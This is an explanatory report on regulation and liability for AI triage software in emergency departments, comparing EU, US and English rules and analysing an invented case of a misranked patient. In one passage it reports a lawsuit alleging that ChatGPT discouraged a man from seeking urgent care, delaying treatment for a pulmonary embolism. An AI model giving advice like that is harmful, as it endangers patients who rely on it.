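| Medical device that needs no outside assessment, such as one a hospital builds for its own use | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |

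Developers' preparation time differs by eight months depending on whether triage software falls under Annex III or only the device rule. The Act's duties to inform patients and to assess the effect on their fundamental rights apply to Annex III systems, so patients could lose these protections if only the device rule applied. The guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even when final, so a developer that wants to be safe should plan for December 2027.

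### Pending changes to European device law

The 2028 duties may change before they take effect. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a simpler law on medical devices, after an evaluation found that the current one had caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks (Amand-Eeckhout, *Medical devices*, 2026). The proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026). The Commission would then add AI requirements to the device rules, taking the AI Act into account (Hogan Lovells, *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*).

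Manufacturers dislike having to satisfy two laws at once, and a single set of rules could be easier to follow and enforce, but the old duties could disappear before equivalent ones replace them. *Medical AI at Risk* (March 2026), by the campaign group Health Action International, raised this objection when members of the European Parliament tried to make a similar change through the AI Act amendment. It warned that medical AI would keep its high-risk label but lose the meaningful obligations that go with it. According to the *AI Digital Health Newsletter* of the industry association MedTech Europe, member states blocked the change, so devices still have to meet both laws. The association now sees the device reform as the best chance to revisit the question.

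That reform is moving quickly. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) says the full Parliament planned to vote in December 2026. Member states adopted their own position on 8 December. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, welcomes some of that position in *Medizinprodukte* but warns that fewer independent checks and weaker AI requirements would leave safety gaps. Its members have a commercial interest because they are paid to carry out such checks, but the warning may still be right. Parliament and the member states must now agree on a single text.

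The reform could also change how strictly device law classifies software. If a triage tool no longer needed an outside assessment, it would probably move from the device rule in Article 6 to Annex III. Its developer could then face an earlier AI Act deadline, even though the change is meant to lighten the burden on developers.

### The FDA's test for decision support

In the United States, a 2016 law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA explains how it interprets this exclusion. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, makes a small correction to the 6 January version, which replaced guidance from 2022. The exclusion has four criteria, and software must meet all of them to avoid regulation as a device. The table applies the criteria to two kinds of triage tool.

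| What the software must do | Acuity score shown to a triage nurse | Chatbot that advises patients |
|---|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices | Passes if it uses one set of vital signs | Passes if it uses only typed answers |
| Display or analyse medical information | Passes | Passes |
| Support or make recommendations to a health care professional, without directing the decision | Doubtful, because a single suggested level may count as a directive | Fails, because the user is a patient |
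| Let the professional review the basis for the recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software | Fails, because the decision is urgent | Fails, because no professional is involved |

The nurse's score would not be exempt from regulation, even with a clear explanation on the screen, because the nurse has to act quickly. The FDA says that a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to be able to review the software's reasoning, and that urgency increases automation bias. This fits the experiments in which explanations did little to stop people from following bad advice.

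Two of the FDA's examples of devices come close to triage. One is software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a professional, as Epic's sepsis model does. The other uses a radiologist's findings to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre. The FDA also treats repeated readings as a pattern, which is another reason a ward alert that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings is a device.

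Urgency can change the regulatory status of otherwise similar software. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that recommends either conservative care or seeing a surgeon for chronic back pain, if it meets the other criteria. It does intend to regulate one that makes such recommendations for acute back pain after an injury. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours is also a device, but the FDA sets no general cut-off for what counts as urgent.

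Developers could challenge this reasoning because Congress did not mention urgency in the four criteria and the guidance is not binding. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no clear basis in the statute. Their legal argument has some force, but the FDA has the better case on safety, because a nurse with a few minutes per patient cannot examine how a model reached its answer.

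The rules for patient-facing chatbots are clearer in principle. The FDA says software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. In practice, the agency chooses not to enforce its rules against some products it considers low-risk. A tool that tells people whether to call an ambulance seems unlikely to be one of them, but a general chatbot may avoid regulation altogether if its maker does not promote it for medical decisions.

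Developers also now have less official advice on what evidence to collect. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software on 7 January 2026. Three weeks later, the revised decision support guidance still referred readers to the international document of the same name.

### American hospitals' duty not to discriminate

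American hospitals that take federal money must also obey Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. A 2024 regulation applies the ban to decision tools. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find out which tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. This duty took effect in May 2025 and applies whether or not the FDA regards a tool as a device. Only Congress can repeal the ban, but a later administration can rewrite the regulation, so hospitals should check the current text.

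The duty to look for tools covers only those that use protected characteristics directly, but the models in the Texas study did more harm when a record described the patient as a heavy user of the emergency department. A hospital that only checked the list of inputs for race would miss that.

### Clinical safety standards in the NHS

In England, the NHS requires a safety assessment of health software whether or not the software is a medical device. The standard DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that uses the product. The manufacturer and the organisation must each appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician trained in managing risk. They must also each keep a hazard log and write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the remaining risks are acceptable.

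Suppose a hospital wants to install a triage model that treats a blank record as a sign of good health. The hazard log should describe how this could harm someone, for example by leaving a patient with heart failure in the waiting room. It should also rate how severe and how likely the harm is, and list the controls, such as a prompt to ask about heart disease. The hospital's clinical safety officer would then have to judge whether nurses on a busy shift will notice the prompt and act on it. The manufacturer can't judge this for every hospital, which is why the NHS has a separate standard for users.

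The main strength of this system is that a named clinician has to examine the risks in the place where staff will use the tool, but that clinician works for the organisation that wants to sell or use it. The standards also require the risks to be acceptable, which a hospital can argue without evidence that the tool improves patients' outcomes.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain. Its rules date from 2002 and follow older European law, under which manufacturers could place much decision support software in the lowest risk class and certify it themselves. The MHRA has said it intends to move more software into higher classes, where an outside body would have to assess it. Since 2024 it has also run the AI Airlock, a programme in which manufacturers and regulators work on the problems of particular AI products before they are used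 more widely. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care, with recommendations due in 2026.

### How the demands compare

The table compares the main duties. The American column lists those that apply if the FDA treats the tool as a device. The European column combines the AI Act's upcoming duties with those under existing device law.

| Subject | European Union | United States | England |
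|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | Developers must look for gaps in their training data, and hospitals must check that the inputs they control are suitable | The FDA can examine the problem when it reviews a device | The hazard log should cover missing data that could harm patients |
| Human oversight | Staff must be able to override the tool, and hospitals must assign trained people to oversee it | The FDA doubts that staff can check urgent advice properly, so it regulates the software | The clinical safety officer judges whether staff can control the risks |
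| Monitoring after launch | Developers must collect data on performance, and hospitals must monitor use | Manufacturers must investigate complaints, and the FDA can order further studies of some devices | Manufacturers must monitor devices, and hospitals must keep their safety cases up to date |
| Reporting serious harm | Manufacturers normally have 15 days, or 10 after a death | Manufacturers normally have 30 days, and hospitals 10 working days | Manufacturers normally have 15 days, or 10 after a death |

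None of these regimes specifies what a triage tool should do when a patient's history is missing. The FDA's guidance comes closest, recommending that software alert the professional to missing or corrupted inputs. That recommendation is for software intended to fall outside device regulation. An urgent triage score cannot qualify, but its developer would still be sensible to follow the recommendation.

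Incident reporting has a more basic weakness, which is that it works best when something visibly breaks. If blood pressures stop reaching a model and a patient in shock waits for an hour, the hospital has an obvious fault to report. But a manufacturer that claims 80% sensitivity for its tool may argue that missing a fifth of critical patients is not an incident, because the tool performed as described. Any extra misses caused by drift would look the same as the expected ones.

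Staff can report a miss only if they connect it to the software, and a nurse who accepted the tool's low-urgency suggestion may think of the error as her own. NHS staff can report misses through a national safety system and suspected device problems directly to the MHRA, but both routes depend on someone noticing. A hospital that regularly counts the critical patients its tool failed to flag will find problems that individual reports would not reveal.

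To avoid duplicate reports, the AI Act leaves the reporting of injuries from medical devices to device law and requires device manufacturers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A manufacturer might therefore have to report a triage device that systematically ranked one ethnic group too low, even if nobody could prove that it had injured a particular patient.

### Where thin evidence is enough

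A developer can often sell triage software lawfully without a trial showing that patients do better. European device law requires clinical evidence, but for software this can consist largely of accuracy results from past records. The AI Act will require an appropriate level of accuracy without setting a minimum. In the United States, the FDA clears many devices as substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This comparison can show that a new model predicts about as well as an old one, even if nobody has shown that the old one helped patients.

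Some tools face even fewer requirements. Where British rules allow a manufacturer to certify its own software, no outside body has to examine the evidence before sale. European hospitals can build devices for their own use under lighter rules if no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. A program that summarises a patient's record without ranking the patient may fall outside American device regulation, because the FDA lists patient summaries among the functions it does not regulate.

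In Europe, a triage tool that is not a medical device can also operate without meeting the AI Act's high-risk duties until the new deadlines. The Act exempts systems already on the market before their deadline, unless the developer later significantly changes the design. As adopted in 2024, it required those intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030. An older model in a private hospital could therefore remain exempt as long as its developer left it largely unchanged, although such a model is also the most likely to have drifted.

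A general chatbot on a patient's phone is probably the least regulated triage tool. If its maker does not intend it for medical use, it may need no device approval in any of these places, and no hospital has to write a safety case for it. Yet it may advise far more people than any emergency department's software, and nobody is required to track what happens to them.

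## Who is liable when a patient is wrongly ranked

A tool that meets every regulatory requirement can still rank a patient wrongly. In a hypothetical case, a 66-year-old man comes to a busy emergency department with nausea and exhaustion. His pulse is 94, he is taking 20 breaths a minute and his oxygen saturation is 94%. He has heart disease and takes a drug that slows his heart, but only the hospital across town has this on file. The triage software treats the blank record as "no known heart disease" and suggests level 3. The nurse has about four minutes for each patient. She does not ask about his heart, he does not mention it, and she accepts the suggestion. Three hours later, his heart stops in the waiting room. He survives with brain damage.

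A wrongly ranked patient could bring claims, mostly in negligence, against the nurse, the supervising physician, the hospital, the software's developer and the company that supplies the hospital's record system. For a negligence claim, he would have to prove that the defendant owed him a duty of care and fell below a reasonable standard, and that this caused his injury. The details differ between countries, and the negligence rules below are mainly English and American.

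### The nurse and the physician

If the man sues the nurse, he must show that a reasonably competent triage nurse would have asked about his heart or ranked him higher. Under the English case *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a professional is generally not negligent if a responsible body of colleagues would have done the same. Later courts added that the colleagues' view must withstand logical scrutiny. American courts also rely mainly on expert witnesses to establish what a reasonable nurse would do.

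The nurse's best defence is that the Emergency Severity Index gives the same result without the software. The patient needed several kinds of test, and none of his vital signs crossed a threshold at decision point D. His lawyer would reply that the heart drug made his pulse look better than it was, that the index's handbook advises nurses to consider older patients' medicines, and that asking about them takes five seconds. The words "no known heart disease" on the screen help her a little, but a court would ask whether a careful nurse would rely on them for a stranger with an empty file.

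A nurse might be in a weaker legal position if she overruled the tool and was wrong. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If the same is true of nurses, fear of a lawsuit gives them a reason to accept suggestions they doubt, on top of any automation bias.

The supervising physician may never have heard of the patient. To hold the physician liable, the patient would have to show that the physician had taken on some responsibility for him and failed to meet it. A physician who was treating sicker patients, and whom nobody consulted, has a strong defence.

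Distance alone is not a defence, however. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, an English case from the 1960s, three night watchmen came to a casualty department vomiting after drinking tea. A nurse telephoned the duty doctor, who told them to go home and call their own doctors. One of them died of arsenic poisoning a few hours later, and the court held that the doctor should have seen him. If the nurse in the invented case had phoned the physician to say the man looked grey, the physician would be in much the same position. A physician who approved the tool's alert threshold, or a rule limiting overrides, might also have to justify that decision.

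### The hospital

The man would probably sue the hospital first, because it can pay. An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work even if its managers did nothing wrong, which lawyers call vicarious liability. If the nurse's negligence caused the injury, the hospital owes the man compensation. Many American emergency physicians are independent contractors, so their hospitals may deny responsibility for them. Courts often reject this defense if the patient reasonably believed the physician was hospital staff.

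The hospital may also have been negligent in how it chose, set up or monitored the tool. The man would argue that a reasonable hospital would have tested the software on patients with no local records, found that it scored them too low, and added a prompt to ask about their history. The hospital would answer that it bought a lawfully marketed product, followed the instructions, trained its staff, and can show that triage improved overall. The overall improvement is a weaker defence than it sounds, because the hospital could have foreseen the risk to this group.

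The patient's easiest claim may be that nobody rechecked him in three hours. If the hospital's own policy requires staff to repeat the vital signs of waiting patients, his lawyer could rely on the missed checks, leave the algorithm out of the case, and avoid an expensive dispute between technical experts.

Courts have already held hospitals liable for errors made before a patient sees a doctor. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait up to four or five hours, although a triage nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes, collapsed at home and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held the trust liable for the misleading information, even though the receptionist was not a clinician. A hospital would find it hard to argue for a different result if its check-in software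 misled patients in the same way.

A 1986 law also requires American hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme, to give everyone who comes to the emergency department an appropriate screening examination. In *Correa v Hospital San Francisco* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld a jury's award to the family of a woman with chest pain. No one at the hospital examined her while she waited, and she went elsewhere and died the same day. But the law mainly protects patients from being treated worse than others, and most courts ask whether the hospital followed its usual procedure. A hospital that ran the same tool on everyone could probably satisfy that test even when the tool ranked a patient wrongly.

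### The developer and the record supplier

The man can accuse the developer of careless design, or he can bring a product liability claim, which concerns the product's safety and not only its maker's care. In many American states he would need to show that a safer design was feasible. He could point to software that displays "history unavailable" and prompts the nurse to ask.

In the United States, the developer can defend itself by arguing that software is a service and not a product, which some courts have accepted. It can also say that the tool performed as documented and that nobody promised it would catch every patient. Its best argument is probably that it sold the tool to professionals, warned them of its limits and left the decision to the nurse. But the man's lawyer could cite the FDA's doubts that a professional in a hurry can check such advice.

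In at least one American case, *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a claim that the design of a hospital's ordering software had misled staff about the care they had scheduled for a patient. The court did not decide whether the software had caused the patient's injury.

When a chatbot advises a patient at home, its maker cannot shift the blame to a nurse. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care and so delayed treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (The News International, *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims*, 2026). Even if he proves what ChatGPT wrote, he will also have to show that the delay harmed him.

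The man's claim against the record supplier depends on why his file was blank. If the hospital across town had never joined a shared record system, the supplier passed on everything it had, and his claim is weak. But suppose the supplier's software requested his file, received an error message and gave the triage tool an empty list of diagnoses. He could then argue that the software was defective because it presented a failed request as a lack of diagnoses. The supplier's best defence would be that the triage developer knew an empty list could mean either.

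### The new European rules on defective products

In the European Union, the man would have a simpler claim against the developer under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It treats software as a product, including AI systems that a hospital uses over the internet, and makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were careful. If the developer is outside the EU, the man can also claim against the software's importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU.

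Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider how people will foreseeably use the product and which other products it will be connected to, so a developer that knows its tool will receive incomplete records has to allow for them. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with the directive's example of a smoke alarm, the court must also consider whether it failed to do so. A triage tool has a similar purpose, but nobody can expect it to flag every critical patient, so one miss should not be enough to prove a defect. The case for a defect would be stronger if the tool treated unknown heart disease as absent.

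The directive also weakens two familiar defences. *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in emergency medicine*, a 2025 review of 27 papers, raises the concern that developers may escape liability by warning that their software can make mistakes. Under the directive, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. If the nurse was also at fault, the developer still owes the patient the same amount, although national law may let it recover part of the money from the hospital. The developer can still argue that the nurse's check is part of the design and makes the product safe enough. The experiments in which clinicians accepted wrong advice would be useful evidence against that argument.

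Developers remain liable for defects that appear after the sale if they control the software's updates, so a developer that let a model drift could not defend itself by showing that the model was safe at launch. In most countries, developers can avoid liability by proving that the best scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That would be difficult here, since researchers showed in 2014 that sicker patients have fuller records.

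The directive does not count information as a product, which gives the record supplier some protection. A diagnosis missing from a record is therefore not a defect in itself, though software that misreports a failed search can be defective. Hospitals may face more liability than they expect. A hospital that builds a model for its own use can count as a manufacturer, even if it is publicly funded. So can a hospital that substantially modifies a model it bought, for example by retraining it in a way that changes its performance and adds a risk the developer had not foreseen.

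The new rules apply to products first marketed from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched that day under neither set of rules, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. Tools already on the market stay under the 1985 directive unless a later update modifies them substantially. If the hospital in the invented case had installed its software in 2024 and the developer had changed little since, the man would probably have to rely on the 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

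Each member state must also pass its own law by 9 December, and many were behind. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). A patient in a country that misses the deadline cannot normally enforce the directive itself against a private company, but judges there must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

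National laws will also differ in places. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that Finland's draft would not let a developer plead that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany and several others keep that defence. Each country decides whether to compensate pain and suffering.

The directive does not help the man sue the hospital for using the tool carelessly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for AI liability rules again in October 2026, and that the centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied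 that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal.

The European Commission's withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive might not have helped a wrongly ranked patient. Its preamble said the directive did not need to cover harm from a human decision when the AI had only provided advice, and most triage tools only advise. A new version would have to drop that limit to cover the ordinary case in which a nurse accepts a bad suggestion.

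### Proving that the ranking caused the harm

Courts don't award compensation for even an obvious mistake unless it caused the injury. A watchman's widow lost her case against a Chelsea hospital because arsenic poisoning would have killed him even if the doctor had seen him promptly.

To win against the developer, the man in the invented case has to show that without the tool's error, the nurse would have put him at level 2, that he would then have been treated in time, and that treatment would have prevented the cardiac arrest, or at least the brain damage. The defendants can dispute each point. Nurses without software also rank many critically ill patients too low, so this nurse might have chosen level 3 anyway. Other level 2 patients may have been waiting two hours that day. His heart might have stopped even in a treatment room, though staff there would have restarted it sooner.

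If each of the three links is 75% likely, given the ones before it, the whole chain is only 42% likely (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). The claimant might still win, because courts usually decide each disputed fact separately and treat it as true once it is more likely than not. A judge who considered the chain as a whole could rule against the claimant on the same evidence.

In England, proof is also all or nothing. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a man's cancer treatment and cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have been cured anyway. By the same reasoning, if prompt care would have given the man in the waiting room a 60% chance of avoiding brain damage, he could get full compensation, but at 40% he would get nothing. A hospital that wrongly delayed 100 such patients at 40% would cause about 40 cases of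 brain damage and might owe compensation for none. Courts in France and several American states can award a share of the damages for the lost chance, which makes more sense when a tool repeats the same mistake.

The new directive eases part of the man's burden of proof. Once he has proved a defect, the court must presume that it caused his injury if such a defect typically causes that kind of injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely, without explaining how the AI works. The developer may rebut either presumption. Neither helps the man prove that the nurse or the hospital was negligent.

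### Which logs would help, and who holds them

Much of this dispute would disappear if someone had kept the right records. The Council of Europe's *Potential impact of AI on the doctor-patient relationship* points out that without the right data, nobody can reconstruct an explanation after a system has produced its output. For the invented case, these would matter most:

| Record | What it could settle | Who usually holds it |
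|---|---|---|
| The tool's inputs, score, threshold and version | Whether the software had "no heart disease" or "unknown" | The developer if the tool runs on its computers, otherwise the hospital |
| What the nurse saw and when she accepted it | Whether she had any warning, and how long she considered it | The hospital |
| The nurse's own level, if she entered one before seeing the suggestion | Whether the tool changed her decision | The hospital |
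| The request for outside records and the reply | Whether the search failed or found nothing | The record supplier and both hospitals |
| Queue, staffing and repeat vital signs | How soon a level 2 patient would have seen a doctor | The hospital |
| Earlier complaints and monitoring results | Whether anyone knew about the problem | The developer and the hospital |

The third row is the most useful and probably the rarest. If the nurse had entered level 2 and then changed it after she saw the suggestion, that would nearly prove the first link in the chain. If she had entered level 3 on her own, the developer would have an excellent defence. The software must also store the original output, because a language model may give a different answer when an expert runs the case again.

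The patient holds none of these records. Under the directive, once he has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose what it has. If the developer refuses, or if the tool lacked logs that safety law requires, the court must presume that the tool was defective. The AI Act's logging duties do not apply yet, so for now an argument based on missing logs depends on other safety rules.

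The patient may still lose his case if the tool's logs are deleted before he sues. Hospitals will have to keep a high-risk tool's logs for only six months, but he has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. A patient with brain damage may not find a lawyer within six months. A hospital should therefore preserve every log as soon as a patient collapses in the waiting room, and its contract should require the developer to do the same.

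### How contracts move the cost

The contract between the developer and the hospital may affect who bears the loss more than the court's division of fault does. Suppose the man's losses come to €4 million, and the court finds the developer 60% responsible (€2.4 million) and the hospital 40% (€1.6 million). In many countries he could collect the whole sum from either of them, and would probably choose the hospital. If the contract limits what the hospital can then recover from the developer to one year's fee of €200,000, the hospital pays the remaining €3.8 million.

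The new directive forbids a manufacturer to limit by contract its liability towards an injured person, so the patient could collect the full amount from the developer instead. But the developer's contract with the hospital may require the hospital to reimburse it for any claim that arises from clinical use. If that term is enforceable under national law, the hospital ultimately pays. The patient gets the money either way, but the developer then has much less financial reason to fix the software.

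A clause requiring staff to verify every output can have a similar effect. The developer can then argue that the hospital broke the contract whenever a nurse accepts a wrong suggestion, even though a nurse with four minutes cannot verify a patient's history at another hospital. Hospitals should refuse to make such promises if they know staff cannot keep them. A small hospital may have little bargaining power, but health services that buy jointly can more easily insist that each party pays for the faults it controls.

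### Who deserves the blame

Legal liability and moral responsibility often differ. A hospital may owe compensation for a nurse's mistake that its managers could not have prevented, and under the new directive a developer may owe compensation even if it took every reasonable precaution. The doctor in *Barnett* did wrong, but his employer owed no damages. The nurse in the invented case may have taken no more care when she accepted the same kind of suggestion for 50 other patients, who by luck came to no harm.

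Critics of how organisations use automation argue that blame falls on the person closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", because that person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. The nurse did not choose the tool, could not see that a blank file had become a "no", and had perhaps 30 people waiting. If the hospital only disciplines her, the next nurse will probably make the same mistake, and other staff may stop reporting errors.

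The opposing argument is that clinicians must answer for their decisions. A patient needs at least one person who takes responsibility for the ranking and will act if it looks wrong. If nurses could always blame the computer, they would have less reason to assess the patient themselves, which would further weaken the safeguard that hospitals and developers rely on. Clinicians already depend on thermometers and laboratory results they cannot check, and they are still expected to ask obvious questions about them.

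The second argument is right about the nurse's duty but does not show that she alone is to blame. She could have asked about his heart, so she should answer for not asking. But she could not have changed how the software handled blank records, tested it on patients from elsewhere or hired another nurse. Those choices belonged to the developer and hospital managers, who had months to make them. Blaming them does not lessen her responsibility, because several people can each be responsible for the same harm. The critics' case is strongest where a hospital lets nurses move a patient only one level from the software's suggestion, since a nurse cannot be fully responsible for a decision she is not allowed to make.

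Some doctors want legal protection, a request that *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) links to AI systems making it less clear what counts as negligence. A shield would be fairer to the nurse, but it could leave the patient with nobody to sue unless the hospital or the developer remained liable. One proposal in *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in emergency medicine* is to charge those involved a fee for a compensation fund separate from direct liability. The fund could pay the man without a long argument about causation, but it would weaken the incentive for developers and hospitals to improve unless it charged more to those whose tools do more harm.

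The same review describes a model in which everyone who develops or deploys a tool shares responsibility. This is meant to stop people from shifting blame, but it could easily encourage them to do so. It would work only if someone wrote down in advance who must handle missing records, who reviews missed patients and who can switch the tool off.

### Explaining the error to the patient

Hospitals owe a wrongly ranked patient an explanation whether or not anyone is liable. In England, the legal duty of candour requires health care providers to tell the patient or the family what they know after a serious safety incident, apologise and follow up in writing. An apology is not in itself an admission of negligence, so providers have little reason to delay one for fear of a lawsuit.

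An honest explanation would mention the software, because otherwise the patient's family may never learn that they could have a claim against its developer. Staff might tell them, "We ranked him as less urgent than he was. The computer had no record of his heart disease, and we did not ask him about it. He then waited three hours without another check." They can say this before anyone knows whether faster care would have saved him, as long as they admit that this is uncertain. "The algorithm made an error" would be worse because it leaves out what staff and managers did.

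### Should patients know that software ranked them?

Hospitals often do not tell patients about such tools in advance. The Council of Europe notes that many regard software that sorts patients by risk as "operational", like bed-management software, and so see no need to mention it. That label does not fit a tool that influences how long a sick person waits. Some institutions do ask for explicit consent before they use AI to identify patients at risk of dying within 48 hours.

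There are reasonable arguments against making a special announcement. Clinicians routinely consult charts and risk scores without telling patients. A person in severe pain cannot evaluate a triage model, and asking for consent at the desk would delay everyone in the queue. Some people might also refuse a tool that would have helped them.

These objections are stronger against asking for consent than against giving notice. Patients have an interest in knowing how a hospital decides who waits, and in this case notice could also have prevented the harm. A sign at the desk could read: "A computer helps us decide who to see first. It may not have your records from other hospitals. Please tell us about any heart or lung disease and the medicines you take." The man might then have mentioned his heart. The nurse would still have to ask, because some patients cannot read the sign or are too ill to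 try.

Patients who object to algorithmic triage could ask a nurse to rank them with the written scale alone, which every department needs for outages anyway. Staff would have to make sure they don't wait longer because of that choice.
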